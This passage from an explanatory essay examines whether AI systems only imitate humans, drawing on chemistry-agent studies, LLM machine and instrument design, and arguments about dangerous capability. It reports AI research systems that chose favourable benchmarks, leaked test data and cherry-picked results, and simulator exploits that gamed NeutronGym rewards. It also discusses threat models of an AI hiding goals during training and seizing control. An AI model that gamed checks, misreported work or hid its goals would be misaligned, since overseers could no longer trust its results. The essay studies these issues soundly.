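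Most of the faults are missing arrows, and the labeller was told to omit an arrow if it was uncertain. An agent that used a result without mentioning it would also appear to have ignored it. Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labeller's decisions. But they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows that were present, so their agreement is little evidence of how many were missing. The labeller was also one of the three models tested, though the table does not suggest that it favoured itself.

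Some evidence may no longer have been available to the agent, because the scaffold shortened earlier tool results to 100 characters when a run exceeded the model's input limit.

The figure for beliefs that were never updated also needs a comparison, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Sonnet 4.5 often responded to contrary evidence, though far from always. It revised a belief after evidence refuted it in 41% of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, compared with 21% and 24% for GPT-4o.

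Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt to the task, but they did not label any human scientists' work in the same way. People also leave results unused and guesses untested, so without a human baseline nobody can tell how much worse the agents are. The study used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and much stronger models had replaced both by late 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with those newer models. Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-4o at revising beliefs and at testing a hypothesis in several ways, so these habits may have improved further since.

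### Starting from part of a successful run

The researchers also tested whether an agent would do better if it began with good work already in its log. They repeated the first steps of an earlier run on the same task, using the real tools, and let the agent continue as if those steps were its own. They repeated either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. They ran 15 attempts per condition on tasks that agents solved 20% to 80% of the time.

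When the agent had to train a program to predict a material's properties, giving it one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate above the baseline. Early steps did not help it identify molecules, identify ions or plan syntheses. On those tasks, success improved only when the agent received almost the whole run.

The paper treats this as evidence that better context cannot repair the agents' reasoning, but there is a simpler explanation. An agent identifying a molecule is likely to begin by requesting its spectra whether or not it later succeeds, so the first steps of a successful run may add little to what the agent would have done anyway. A nearly complete run contains most of the evidence and perhaps the answer, so an agent could succeed by finishing it. In this experiment, the researchers also measured whether agents succeeded, not whether they used their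 evidence.

Agents given most of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time on the molecule and ion tasks, compared with at least 40% when training a prediction program. In the harder domains, they rarely recovered from mistaken reasoning in their own log. This resembles the way agents follow stored workflows that do not suit a new task.

The paper also emphasizes that agents could not succeed consistently. On the molecule and ion tasks, the probability of succeeding on all four to six attempts fell below 5%. This is unsurprising, because an agent that succeeds on half its attempts succeeds five times in a row only 3% of the time.

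### Is the missing step a matter of copying?

Imitation could produce this behaviour. Scientific papers usually leave out the hypotheses that the researchers abandoned, so a model that learns from papers often sees evidence support a conclusion but rarely sees it change one. It could learn that a report should contain a test without learning that the test might overturn the conclusion. People also use the excuse about the simulation when a result is inconvenient.

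Rewarding only the final answer could have the same effect, because it does not penalize unsound steps. The agent may also lack the ability to think of a better structure and so submit the one it has. The study does not separate these explanations, because it labelled finished models and did not vary their training.

A paired test could at least show how much the evidence affects the answer. Researchers could stop a run just after the agent proposes a structure, then give the agent either a spectrum that fits the structure or one that does not. Here the feature is keeping the proposed structure, and the reason for it is that the spectrum fits. An agent that kept its proposal equally often in both cases would have an R of 0, however carefully it discussed the spectrum. This test would avoid the problem of missing arrows, and researchers could also give it to human chemists.

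### The enzyme system that Claude reported

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a biological finding by agents running its model Claude Mythos 5. The agents were asked to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

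*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and a second reviewing it. The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

The finding came from a side investigation, in which one agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before it filed a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The evenly spaced repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but ART lacks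 the genes that accompany CRISPR.

The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), points out that an ordinary automated search looks only for features its designers chose in advance, so it would miss an anomaly like this one. The agent noticed the anomaly and followed it up in several ways, which the agents in the April study seldom did. Still, one success does not show how often the other sessions overlooked a similar clue.

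People did the laboratory work and found that the bacterial virus's repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology, according to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

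Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery comes when somebody works out what the system does. Nobody has yet done that for ART.

The other dispute is about originality. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that he said his unpublished doctoral work had described it first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he also said his team had been sharing its research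 with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with the model. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*.

The agent's literature search could not have settled who was first, because it could not find unpublished work. Even if information from the Copenhagen team had reached the model, the model would have copied a result rather than an incidental feature of how scientists work. The dispute bears on who deserves credit and how much the agents can do alone, but it does not cast doubt on the repeats. If two groups found them independently, that is further evidence that the pattern is real.

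### Right results and justified ones

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it" until developers train models to reason well. But evidence found later can still justify a result. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence that followed.

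Mo applies this to a project in which neural networks found patterns in the mathematics of knots. Nobody could follow the networks' reasoning, but that no longer mattered once mathematicians proved the resulting conjectures. The same is true when a proof checker has verified an AI's proof of an open problem. For ART, the laboratory result supports the claim that the repeats produce RNAs, regardless of how the agent noticed them.

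The process matters more when no such check is available. The researchers running the benchmark know which molecule is correct, but a chemist with an unknown compound does not. If an agent is right 55 times out of 100, the chemist can't tell from its answers alone which 45 are wrong. A log in which the agent dismisses a refutation is a good reason to doubt that answer. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiments, answers that followed valid traces were right far more often than those that followed invalid ones.

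Checking also takes a lot of work. People could review all 19 reports from the enzyme search, but nobody can test each of the 200 million protein structures that the program AlphaFold has predicted. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 receptor structures in which AlphaFold 3, a later version, got the overall shapes right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to the receptors.

A finished paper is a poor substitute for either kind of evidence. Mo describes a 2025 evaluation by Luo and others, separate from *ParanoiaEval*, of two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. They found that the systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused performance measures, and selected results after seeing them. Human researchers do all of these things too. Luo and others also found that readers could easily miss these faults in the paper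 alone and needed the logs and code to detect them. According to Mo, no major journal requires researchers to submit such logs.

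## Machines and instruments designed by language models

Engineers who see an example before they start designing tend to repeat its features, including its faults. Jansson and Smith (1991) first demonstrated this in an experiment and called it design fixation. They asked students to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for the blind or a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws. Those students tended to repeat its main features, even when told to avoid particular ones.

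Jansson and Smith ran one experiment with 31 students from a senior mechanical engineering course, according to *Design fixation*, 导图社区's online mind map of their paper. They randomly assigned 15 students to a control group and 16 to a group that saw an example. In the coffee-cup experiment, they counted how many designs would leak, how many had straws and how many had mouthpieces.

The experiment needs a control group because a straw is an obvious idea that some students would use without seeing the picture. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* asks whether people repeat an example's features because they unconsciously conform to it, or only because common ideas are likely to come up anyway. Training may also matter. When Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment, mechanical engineers fixated on the example but industrial designers did not.

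### Repeated ideas and copied flaws

A language model could show fixation by producing designs that are all alike or by reproducing a fault from an example. Most of the evidence is about sameness. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) had ten novice designers create office chairs with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, then compared the 96 designs with 105 entries from the Red Dot design contest.

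Of the distinct keywords in ChatGPT's chair descriptions, 67.4% did not appear in the Red Dot entries, while 78.2% of the Red Dot keywords did not appear in ChatGPT's descriptions. Chen and colleagues infer that the human designs were more diverse. But the Red Dot entries contained more keywords each, about 10.5 compared with 7.4, and longer descriptions usually include more distinct words. The images are better evidence that the human designs were more diverse. On the researchers' measure, Midjourney's chairs differed from one another by an average of 0.059 in shape and 0.069 in colour, compared with 0.070 and 0.082 for the Red Dot entries.

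Some of the ideas ChatGPT repeated did not fit the request. One participant wanted a soft, cosy chair on the theme of a cloud, and ChatGPT kept describing sleek high-tech offices, apparently because of cloud computing. But a common idea isn't necessarily a bad one. ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "ergonomic" may be dull, but there is nothing wrong with a chair being ergonomic.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models show fixation-like behaviour because an early idea influences the text they write after it. According to the paper, written reasoning should help by delaying the details and making the model look for variety.

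The closest thing to a copied flaw is an error category in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a benchmark of engineering design tasks. "Prior knowledge overreliance" means a model applied a memorized pattern or textbook solution without adapting it to the task. The category doesn't establish the cause of the error, since a model may also use a textbook solution because it can't work out a better one. A more direct test would repeat the coffee-cup experiment with a model, including the flawed example in only half of the prompts and comparing the number of leaks and straws in the two halves.

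### A machine written as a program

A simulator can show both whether a design looks right and whether it works. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the machine-building game Besiege into a test called BesiegeField. A model receives a task, such as throwing a boulder as far as possible, and a list of 27 standard parts that includes logs, wheels, hinges, springs and powered rotating blocks.

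The model writes the machine as a list of construction steps. It starts with a root block, and each later step adds a part and specifies the existing part and face it attaches to. One step might attach part 4, a log, to face 2 of part 1. A spring attaches to two parts. The software rejects the machine if it cannot read the list or if parts overlap badly. Otherwise it runs the machine in the simulator, where powered parts switch on according to a fixed schedule, so the score depends on the structure rather than on skilful control.

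Nine models each tried eight times to design a catapult. The simulator could build 50 of the 72 machines, but many of these threw badly or not at all. All ten buildable machines by OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored zero. Zhang and colleagues did not have people rate how convincing the machines looked, so the failure rate among plausible-looking ones is unknown.

Gemini 2.5 Pro designed a catapult whose overall mechanism was feasible, but the container that held the boulder was in the wrong place, and the machine failed to throw it. The researchers moved the container slightly by hand, and the revised catapult launched the boulder.

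A model could make this mistake because it had copied only the appearance of catapults, or because it understood the mechanism but lost track of where the parts were. There is good evidence that models do lose track. When the researchers asked models to list the overlapping parts in faulty machines, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.6% of the overlaps and no other model found more than 20.8%. In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemini's written design reasoning to other models. Those models then built machines that looked more like catapults and often worked better, but the models still had trouble placing parts precisely.

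### What simulation feedback changes

To improve the first designs, the researchers had a model criticize and revise each machine without running it. They then ran the revised machine, gave the model a summary of what happened, and asked for further revisions. The table shows average catapult scores at each stage, counting only machines the simulator could build.

| Model | First design | After criticism alone | After simulation feedback |
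|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.49 | 8.18 | 15.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.17 | 5.38 | 9.10 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.75 | 1.61 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 0.98 | 4.82 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 4.34 | 0.31 | 4.62 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.18 | 5.29 | No valid machine |
| GPT-5 | 3.87 | 5.35 | No valid machine |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.59 | No valid machine | No valid machine |

Criticism alone had mixed results. With simulation feedback, the six models that still had a valid machine all ended with higher scores than their first designs, though Doubao only barely. Part of this gain came from selection, because the system tried several revisions at each step and kept the most promising. But selection alone was not enough, since a program that made random changes and kept whatever scored best averaged only 0.91.

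The content of the feedback also mattered. Gemini's catapults averaged 9.68 when it received only a score and 14.89 when it also received a basic description of the boulder's flight. Four of the six models did better with full feedback than with the score alone. A model can see from a low score that its catapult failed, but a description of the boulder flying backwards also gives it a hint about what to fix.

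The researchers also tested an agent they call Codex 5.5. With access to images of its machines, it averaged 47.98 on the car-building task, above Gemini's 29.96, but only 5.92 on the catapult. A car mostly needs wheels that face the right way, while a catapult's parts also have to move together with the right timing.

Fifty-seven people without expert training spent up to 90 minutes working on either a catapult or a machine for carrying a stone. They did better than the models on the catapult and about as well on the stone carrier. People often switched between small repairs and complete redesigns, whereas models tended to keep repairing the mechanism they had started with.

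About half of the participants first read a design plan by Gemini, without being told that an AI had written it. They mentioned an average of 1.55 types of mechanism in interviews and questionnaires, compared with 2.18 for people who had no plan. This resembles Jansson and Smith's result, with a model's plan instead of the picture. But the study counted the mechanisms people mentioned, and the plan was not deliberately flawed.

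### Imitation followed by reward

Zhang and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 9,982 machines that Gemini had designed, together with Gemini's reasoning. After this imitation stage, they used reinforcement learning with rewards from the simulator. These are the results for 50 machines at each stage:

| Training | Best catapult | Average catapult | Best car | Average car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
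| None | 2.41 | 0.06 | 19.10 | 4.97 |
| Imitation | 5.54 | 0.11 | 20.23 | 4.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.92 | 0.13 | 24.08 | 3.72 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.14 | 0.14 | 45.72 | 5.05 |

The combination produced the best machines, but the averages barely changed. Fifty catapults with an average score of 0.14 total about 7 points, roughly the score of the best one, so a single machine accounted for nearly all the points. Another sample of 50 could give quite a different result, though the best score also rose during training, which makes the improvement more credible. The low average matters less to a designer who can simulate many candidates, since only one has to be good.

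Reinforcement learning mostly improved the positions, supports and orientations of parts in a mechanism the model already used. It seldom led to a different mechanism, and the designs became more alike. In a run without the imitation stage, the average number of changes needed to turn one catapult's list of parts into another's fell from 10.9 after 40 training steps to 2.4 after 400. The average for human players' catapults was 15.7. Reward can therefore make designs repetitive even without further training on examples, so similarity alone is poor evidence of copying.

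### Particle detectors

Reinforcement learning also produced the strongest overall designs in a comparison by Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, which used simplified versions of two detectors. A calorimeter measures a particle's energy with layers of sensors inside a block of absorbing material, and the designer chooses the position and type of each layer. A magnetic spectrometer measures momentum from how much a magnet bends a particle's path, and the designer chooses where to put the tracking stations and how fine their sensors should be. Both designs must stay within a limited budget.

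Four language models, none trained on the task, each proposed 350 complete designs. Their prompts contained the constraints and summaries of the best designs so far. Before scoring a design, a program corrected anything that broke the constraints, for example by removing overlapping layers. The table gives the spread of the measurements as a percentage, so lower is better. Hadrons are particles such as protons.

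| Design | Energy of 50 GeV hadrons | Energy of 100 GeV hadrons | Momentum at 10 GeV | Momentum at 100 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced sensors | 32.13 | 25.19 | 5.76 | 13.27 |
| GPT-5 | 28.98 | 21.11 | 4.28 | 10.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.69 | 19.76 | 4.05 | 9.23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.60 | 20.22 | 4.01 | 9.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.57 | 20.09 | 4.18 | 9.85 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.29 | 18.07 | 3.49 | 7.95 |

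The models moved away from even spacing towards more structured layouts. On the hadron measurements, Gemini closed about 70% of the gap between the evenly spaced calorimeter and the one from reinforcement learning. But on electromagnetic showers, which electrons and photons produce, three of the four models had slightly worse results than even spacing.

Fine adjustment accounted for some of the remaining gap. When a conventional optimizer shifted the layers in Gemini's calorimeters, the spread for 100 GeV hadrons fell to 18.06%, matching reinforcement learning. The optimizer could not change the type of sensor, which may explain why it did not close every gap.

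Zoccheddu and colleagues attribute the sensible layouts to what the models had learned about detectors before the experiment. That is plausible, but the models also saw earlier successes and had their mistakes corrected. Comparing the models with a program that randomly changed the best design so far, under the same rules, would show how much their knowledge added. The small GPT-OSS-20B did better than GPT-5 on all four measures in the table, so breadth of knowledge was probably not the main factor.

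### Checking that a task requires design

A high score is evidence of design ability only if no simpler method can achieve it. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) contains tasks based on instruments that direct a beam of neutrons at a sample to study its structure. In a fixed layout, an agent sets two or three numbers, such as the width of a guide that carries the neutrons, and a standard physics simulator calculates the resulting beam.

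In an early task, the agent had to deliver as many neutrons as possible within certain limits. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 18.0% to 98.7%. Ding and Do then found that a simple rule that copied two limits from the prompt into the answer passed 96.3% of the tasks. In another early task, opening two pinholes as wide as possible let the beam leak around a barrier and hit the detector. The simulator counted the leak as signal, and one such design scored 11,992 times the target.

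They now check each type of task before using it to measure ability. They try the same fixed answer on every task, rules that use numbers from the prompt, and each task's solution on all the others. They reject the task type if a copying rule works, or if the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the best fixed answer's pass rate is above 20%.

These checks missed one fault. In one task, the agent had to design a curved guide that matched the beam from a hidden design. In about a quarter of cases the hidden design filtered nothing out, so any guide that was transparent enough would pass. No single answer passed often enough to trigger the limit, so Ding and Do now also check how varied the successful designs are.

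The task that replaced the early ones requires the agent to match the width and spread of a hidden design's beam to within 5%. Giving the same answer every time passes at most 4.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 11.3% to 76.7%, and to 69.0% in a second run. Frontier models passed 98–99% of a 100-task subset without any training on it.

The reward gave credit for near misses. For a design that ran properly, it was

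reward = 0.75 + 0.25 × min(r, 2)

where r is the permitted error divided by the design's worst error. If the permitted error is 5%, a design that is off by 10% has an r of 0.5 and earns 0.875, while one that is off by 5% earns 1. The agent therefore benefits from getting closer even before it passes. When Ding and Do rewarded only passes, the trained model's success rate was just 16.7%.

An ordinary optimizer with the same number of simulations passed 13.3% of the tasks, and 81.0% when it started from an answer calculated with the equations of optics. The trained model did almost as well without being given the equations, so it had probably learned something useful about how the settings affect the beam.

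Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts lowered its success rate from 40.3% to 31.3% on an earlier version of the tasks. Ding and Do suggest that the model learned moves that suited the situations it already handled but were wrong in others, much like the driving programs that failed in unfamiliar situations. This result can't be fairly compared with the later reinforcement learning, because the tasks differed and a label in the earlier feedback was wrong.

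They also asked seven models to rebuild published instruments from detailed specifications. In a pilot, four of seven runs retrieved the original file, so the researchers blocked access to it. The best model then rebuilt 7 of 16 instruments. Claude Sonnet 5 could write one of the 16 original files from memory but failed the corresponding task, so memorized files do not explain its successes. No model reached the target when asked to improve an instrument, though only one such task was scored.

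### The antenna that looked like a bent paperclip

NeutronGym's scored tasks all fix the layout, so they cannot test whether a model would invent an unfamiliar one. Design by search can produce unfamiliar designs because it needs no examples of human work. The best-known case is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006.

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center used an evolutionary algorithm to design a spacecraft antenna. The algorithm began with random wire shapes and calculated how well each would send and receive signals. It then kept the better shapes, altered and recombined them, and repeated the process for many generations. The result was a short wire with several odd bends, a shape few engineers would have drawn. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team revised the requirements and evolved a new antenna.

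This process did not reward resemblance to earlier antennas, just as training a game-playing system without human games does not reward human-like moves. People still shaped the result by setting the requirements and choosing to make the antenna from wire. They also built and tested it, since a design that scores well in a simulator may not work when built.

Search can produce familiar designs as well as strange ones. If it starts from human designs and makes small changes, it may only refine them, as reinforcement learning mostly did with the catapults. The final design depends on the starting point, the permitted changes and how designs are scored.

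### When the familiar form is better

A conventional design may have features that are useful for reasons the simulator doesn't model. Suppose an optimizer removes a gap beside a bolt to make a machine smaller. The simulated machine works just as well, but in a real one the gap leaves room for a spanner. Standard bolt sizes, rounded corners and removable panels can also look arbitrary in a simulation that leaves out manufacturing and repair.

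BesiegeField omits material properties, manufacturing processes, tolerances, safety margins and cost. If these do not affect the score, optimizing for it does nothing to protect them. An optimizer may even exploit their absence by choosing dimensions that work in the simulator but no workshop could reproduce exactly.

Suppose an unusual catapult throws a boulder 20 metres if its pivot is in the right place, but only 5 metres if the pivot is 2 millimetres off. A conventional one throws 17 metres, or 16 with the same error. In a simulation where the pivot is always placed perfectly, the unusual design throws farther. If half of the real machines have the error, the unusual design averages 12.5 metres and the conventional one 16.5.

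NeutronGym is a mild example of such sensitivity. When Ding and Do repeated the simulations of 230 successful designs with different random numbers, 80% passed all three repeats and 5% failed all three. Most of the failures were close to the permitted error. A designer who expected this variation would leave a margin, even if that lowered the score somewhat.

The antenna was a good candidate for an unfamiliar form. Nobody could service it in orbit, so ease of repair had no value, and engineers could build and test it before launch. An unfamiliar form is less suitable for a pump that mechanics have to dismantle every year.

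A paired test could show whether a model keeps a familiar feature for its purpose. Researchers could ask for the same pump for two settings, a factory with a maintenance crew and a sealed, disposable device, and compare how often the designs include a removable panel. Similar rates in both settings would point to habit, even if the panel is right for the factory.

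## Whether copying limits dangerous capability

An AI system that can only repeat what people have done might write a fraudulent email or break into a poorly protected computer, but it could not invent a new kind of weapon or take control of the world. Several writers have argued that learning from human examples does impose a limit of this kind, though they disagree about what it prevents.

### Correlation without explanation

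Edlyn Levine, a physics researcher at Harvard (not the Levine who co-wrote the brake-light paper), argues in *Cargo Cult AI* (2023) that neural networks find correlations but cannot ask why things happen, so they fail in situations unlike those in their training data. A network trained on Tycho Brahe's astronomical measurements could predict where the known planets will appear from Earth, but not how the planets of another star would move. Johannes Kepler found general laws in the same measurements, and Isaac Newton later explained orbits and falling apples with one theory. Levine thinks AI will need new kinds of algorithm to make advances like these.

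Levine also describes drums of different shapes that produce exactly the same sound. Mathematicians discovered this by studying the equation for a vibrating surface, and no collection of recordings could reveal which shape made the sound. But a human listener couldn't tell from recordings alone either. The example counts against AI only if AI cannot do the mathematics, which was a more reasonable assumption in 2023 than it is now.

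*Status Quo Engines*, Ilana Goldowitz Jimenez's 2023 entry in the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, draws on another of Feynman's stories. At a Brazilian university in 1951, Feynman met physics students who could recite laws and solve the kinds of problem they had practised but could not apply the same equations to real objects. Goldowitz Jimenez argues that AI training produces a similar imitation of knowledge, and that in a field where no AI is close to real ability, every apparent success will come from misleading the people who judge it, even if nobody intends this.

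Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* how likely it was that by 2043 developers would have AI that could cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks. Goldowitz Jimenez's essay put the probability extremely low. One of its examples is AlphaFold, which learned mostly from proteins that scientists had managed to crystallize. Many proteins have no single fixed shape, and researchers came to recognize these partly because attempts to crystallize them failed. A program that only extended the existing records might never have revealed that such proteins existed.

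The essay allows that such systems could still be dangerous. Feynman's students, for example, could be dangerous if somebody put them in charge of a nuclear project because they seemed to know physics. But that danger comes from misplaced trust and is very different from that of a brilliant physicist who means harm.

Some of the robot arms resemble Feynman's students, since they were reliable only in familiar scenes. But better-chosen demonstrations made one arm far more reliable at unfamiliar positions, so a system that learns from people can sometimes solve problems it hasn't practised.

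### An imitator would not do what no human has done

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even an advanced imitator of humans should be very unlikely to gain total control over humanity and allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would allow extinction if they had it. A system that did both of these things would be a very poor imitation of a person, whereas training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people.

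Cohen and Hutter respond to six counterarguments, one of which is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might decide that the best way to reach its goals is to take control. They reply that imitating a person requires plans of human quality, not the best possible plans. Working out a plan is also different from carrying it out. To imitate someone who wants to make computers, the system might work out which emails that person would send, but the counterargument includes no reason why any part of the system would send them.

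Another counterargument is that a model might treat its own text as a story about an AI conquering the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author doesn't know how to conquer the world. An accurate imitation of the author would therefore describe a conquest without containing a plan that works.

A harder case is a hidden component with its own goals, which imitates people during training so that it can act differently later. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a component would add nothing to the imitation except allowing it to happen, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They acknowledge that their argument is inconclusive because it depends on how the network is built.

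The argument is plausible, but it covers only total control followed by extinction. A perfect imitation of a fraudster would commit fraud. Even if each copy behaved just like a person, someone could run thousands of copies at once, which no individual fraudster can do.

It also assumes that the imitation stays accurate where it matters. The driving programs stopped imitating well once they were in control, but they failed clumsily, which gives Cohen and Hutter some support. A poor imitation is much more likely to be incompetent than to be skilled at something no human has done.

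The main limitation is that the argument applies to systems trained only to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think that advanced reinforcement learning systems that plan over long periods pose a serious risk of extinction, and they want regulators to treat the two types differently. The leading models of 2026 have had both kinds of training, so they do not fit neatly into either category.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

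*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) explains that even training on human text alone does not limit a model to human ability. Suppose a web page gives 10,403 followed by its prime factors, 101 and 103. The writer could have chosen the two primes and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict the factors, which is much harder than multiplication when the numbers are large. Similarly, scientists write up their results after seeing them, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the experiment.

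A person can make an arithmetic slip without trying, but predicting it may require knowing both the correct method and how that person tends to depart from it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play a character's errors without being prone to them herself.

This shows that training to predict text keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not that any model will surpass it. A model that cannot factor large numbers can still reduce its penalty by writing two numbers of about the right length that look prime. It has learned the form of the answer without the content, as Levine and Goldowitz Jimenez would expect.

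Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised related objections. One noted that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of the score a particular system can reach. Another wrote that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped training models only to predict human text.

### Outperforming one's teachers

A model can also do better than the people it learned from without having any skill that they all lack. Suppose a chess position has two plausible moves, one good and one bad, and each player has a 60% chance of finding the good one. If three players vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

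0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The probability that the vote is right rises to about 85% with 25 voters and 98% with 101. But if all the players share misconceptions and so make the same mistakes in the same positions, the vote is right only 60% of the time, however many take part.

A model trained on a very large number of such players would learn to give the good move a probability of 60%. If it chose moves at random according to its probabilities, it would do no better than the players. If it always chose the most likely move, it would follow the majority and find the good move every time. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model favour its most likely option.

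*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that learned chess by predicting moves in online games. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. At a very low temperature, both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, so the vote probably had fewer differing errors to cancel.

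Much of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where avoiding a blunder greatly changed the chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing such errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

A model can be more accurate than the sources it copies even when each source is usually wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text by 100 simulated experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert had 20% of the facts right, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were wrong in different ways, so the right answer was still the most common one.

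Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can combine knowledge from several sources. If one source names a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, a model could work out where the company's founder was born, even though neither source contains the full answer. Combining knowledge matters more for dangerous capability than voting does, because it may produce an answer that nobody had.

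Voting does not remove an incidental feature that most people share, such as a useless backup that most programmers add. A model can therefore outperform the people it learned from by avoiding their individual mistakes, while still copying their common habits.

### Learning without human examples

Training on outcomes can remove the need for human examples, as the evolutionary search for NASA's antenna did. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, began by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

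Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), explain how this worked. In each position, a neural network gave every move a probability, p, and predicted the result of the game, v. A search used these estimates to explore possible continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move. The moves it explored most received higher probabilities, π, which were usually a better guide than the network's own. Apart from a small term that kept the network's weights from growing too large, training then reduced

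(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum covers all the moves. The second part is like the penalty for text prediction, except that the network learned to predict the choices of its own search instead of a person's. The first part tied its judgement of positions to who won.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The two programs differed in several ways, so Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert human moves. This network predicted those moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The driving experiments had shown a similar gap between predicting an expert's actions and performing well.

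AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. Its training favored a human convention only if the convention helped it win. It was also surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", a type of capture that human players learn early.

Go is an unusually easy setting for this method because the rules never change and a program can score a finished game instantly and without error. AlphaGo Zero shows that human examples need not limit a system when these conditions hold, but they don't hold for most dangerous activities.

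### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics now provides strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange known solutions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and there was no existing proof for the model to copy. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

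The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already checked that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the argument. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

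These checks rule out the possibility that the work only looks like a proof. Appearance is a poor guide in this field, even for human work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, posted at about the same time. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

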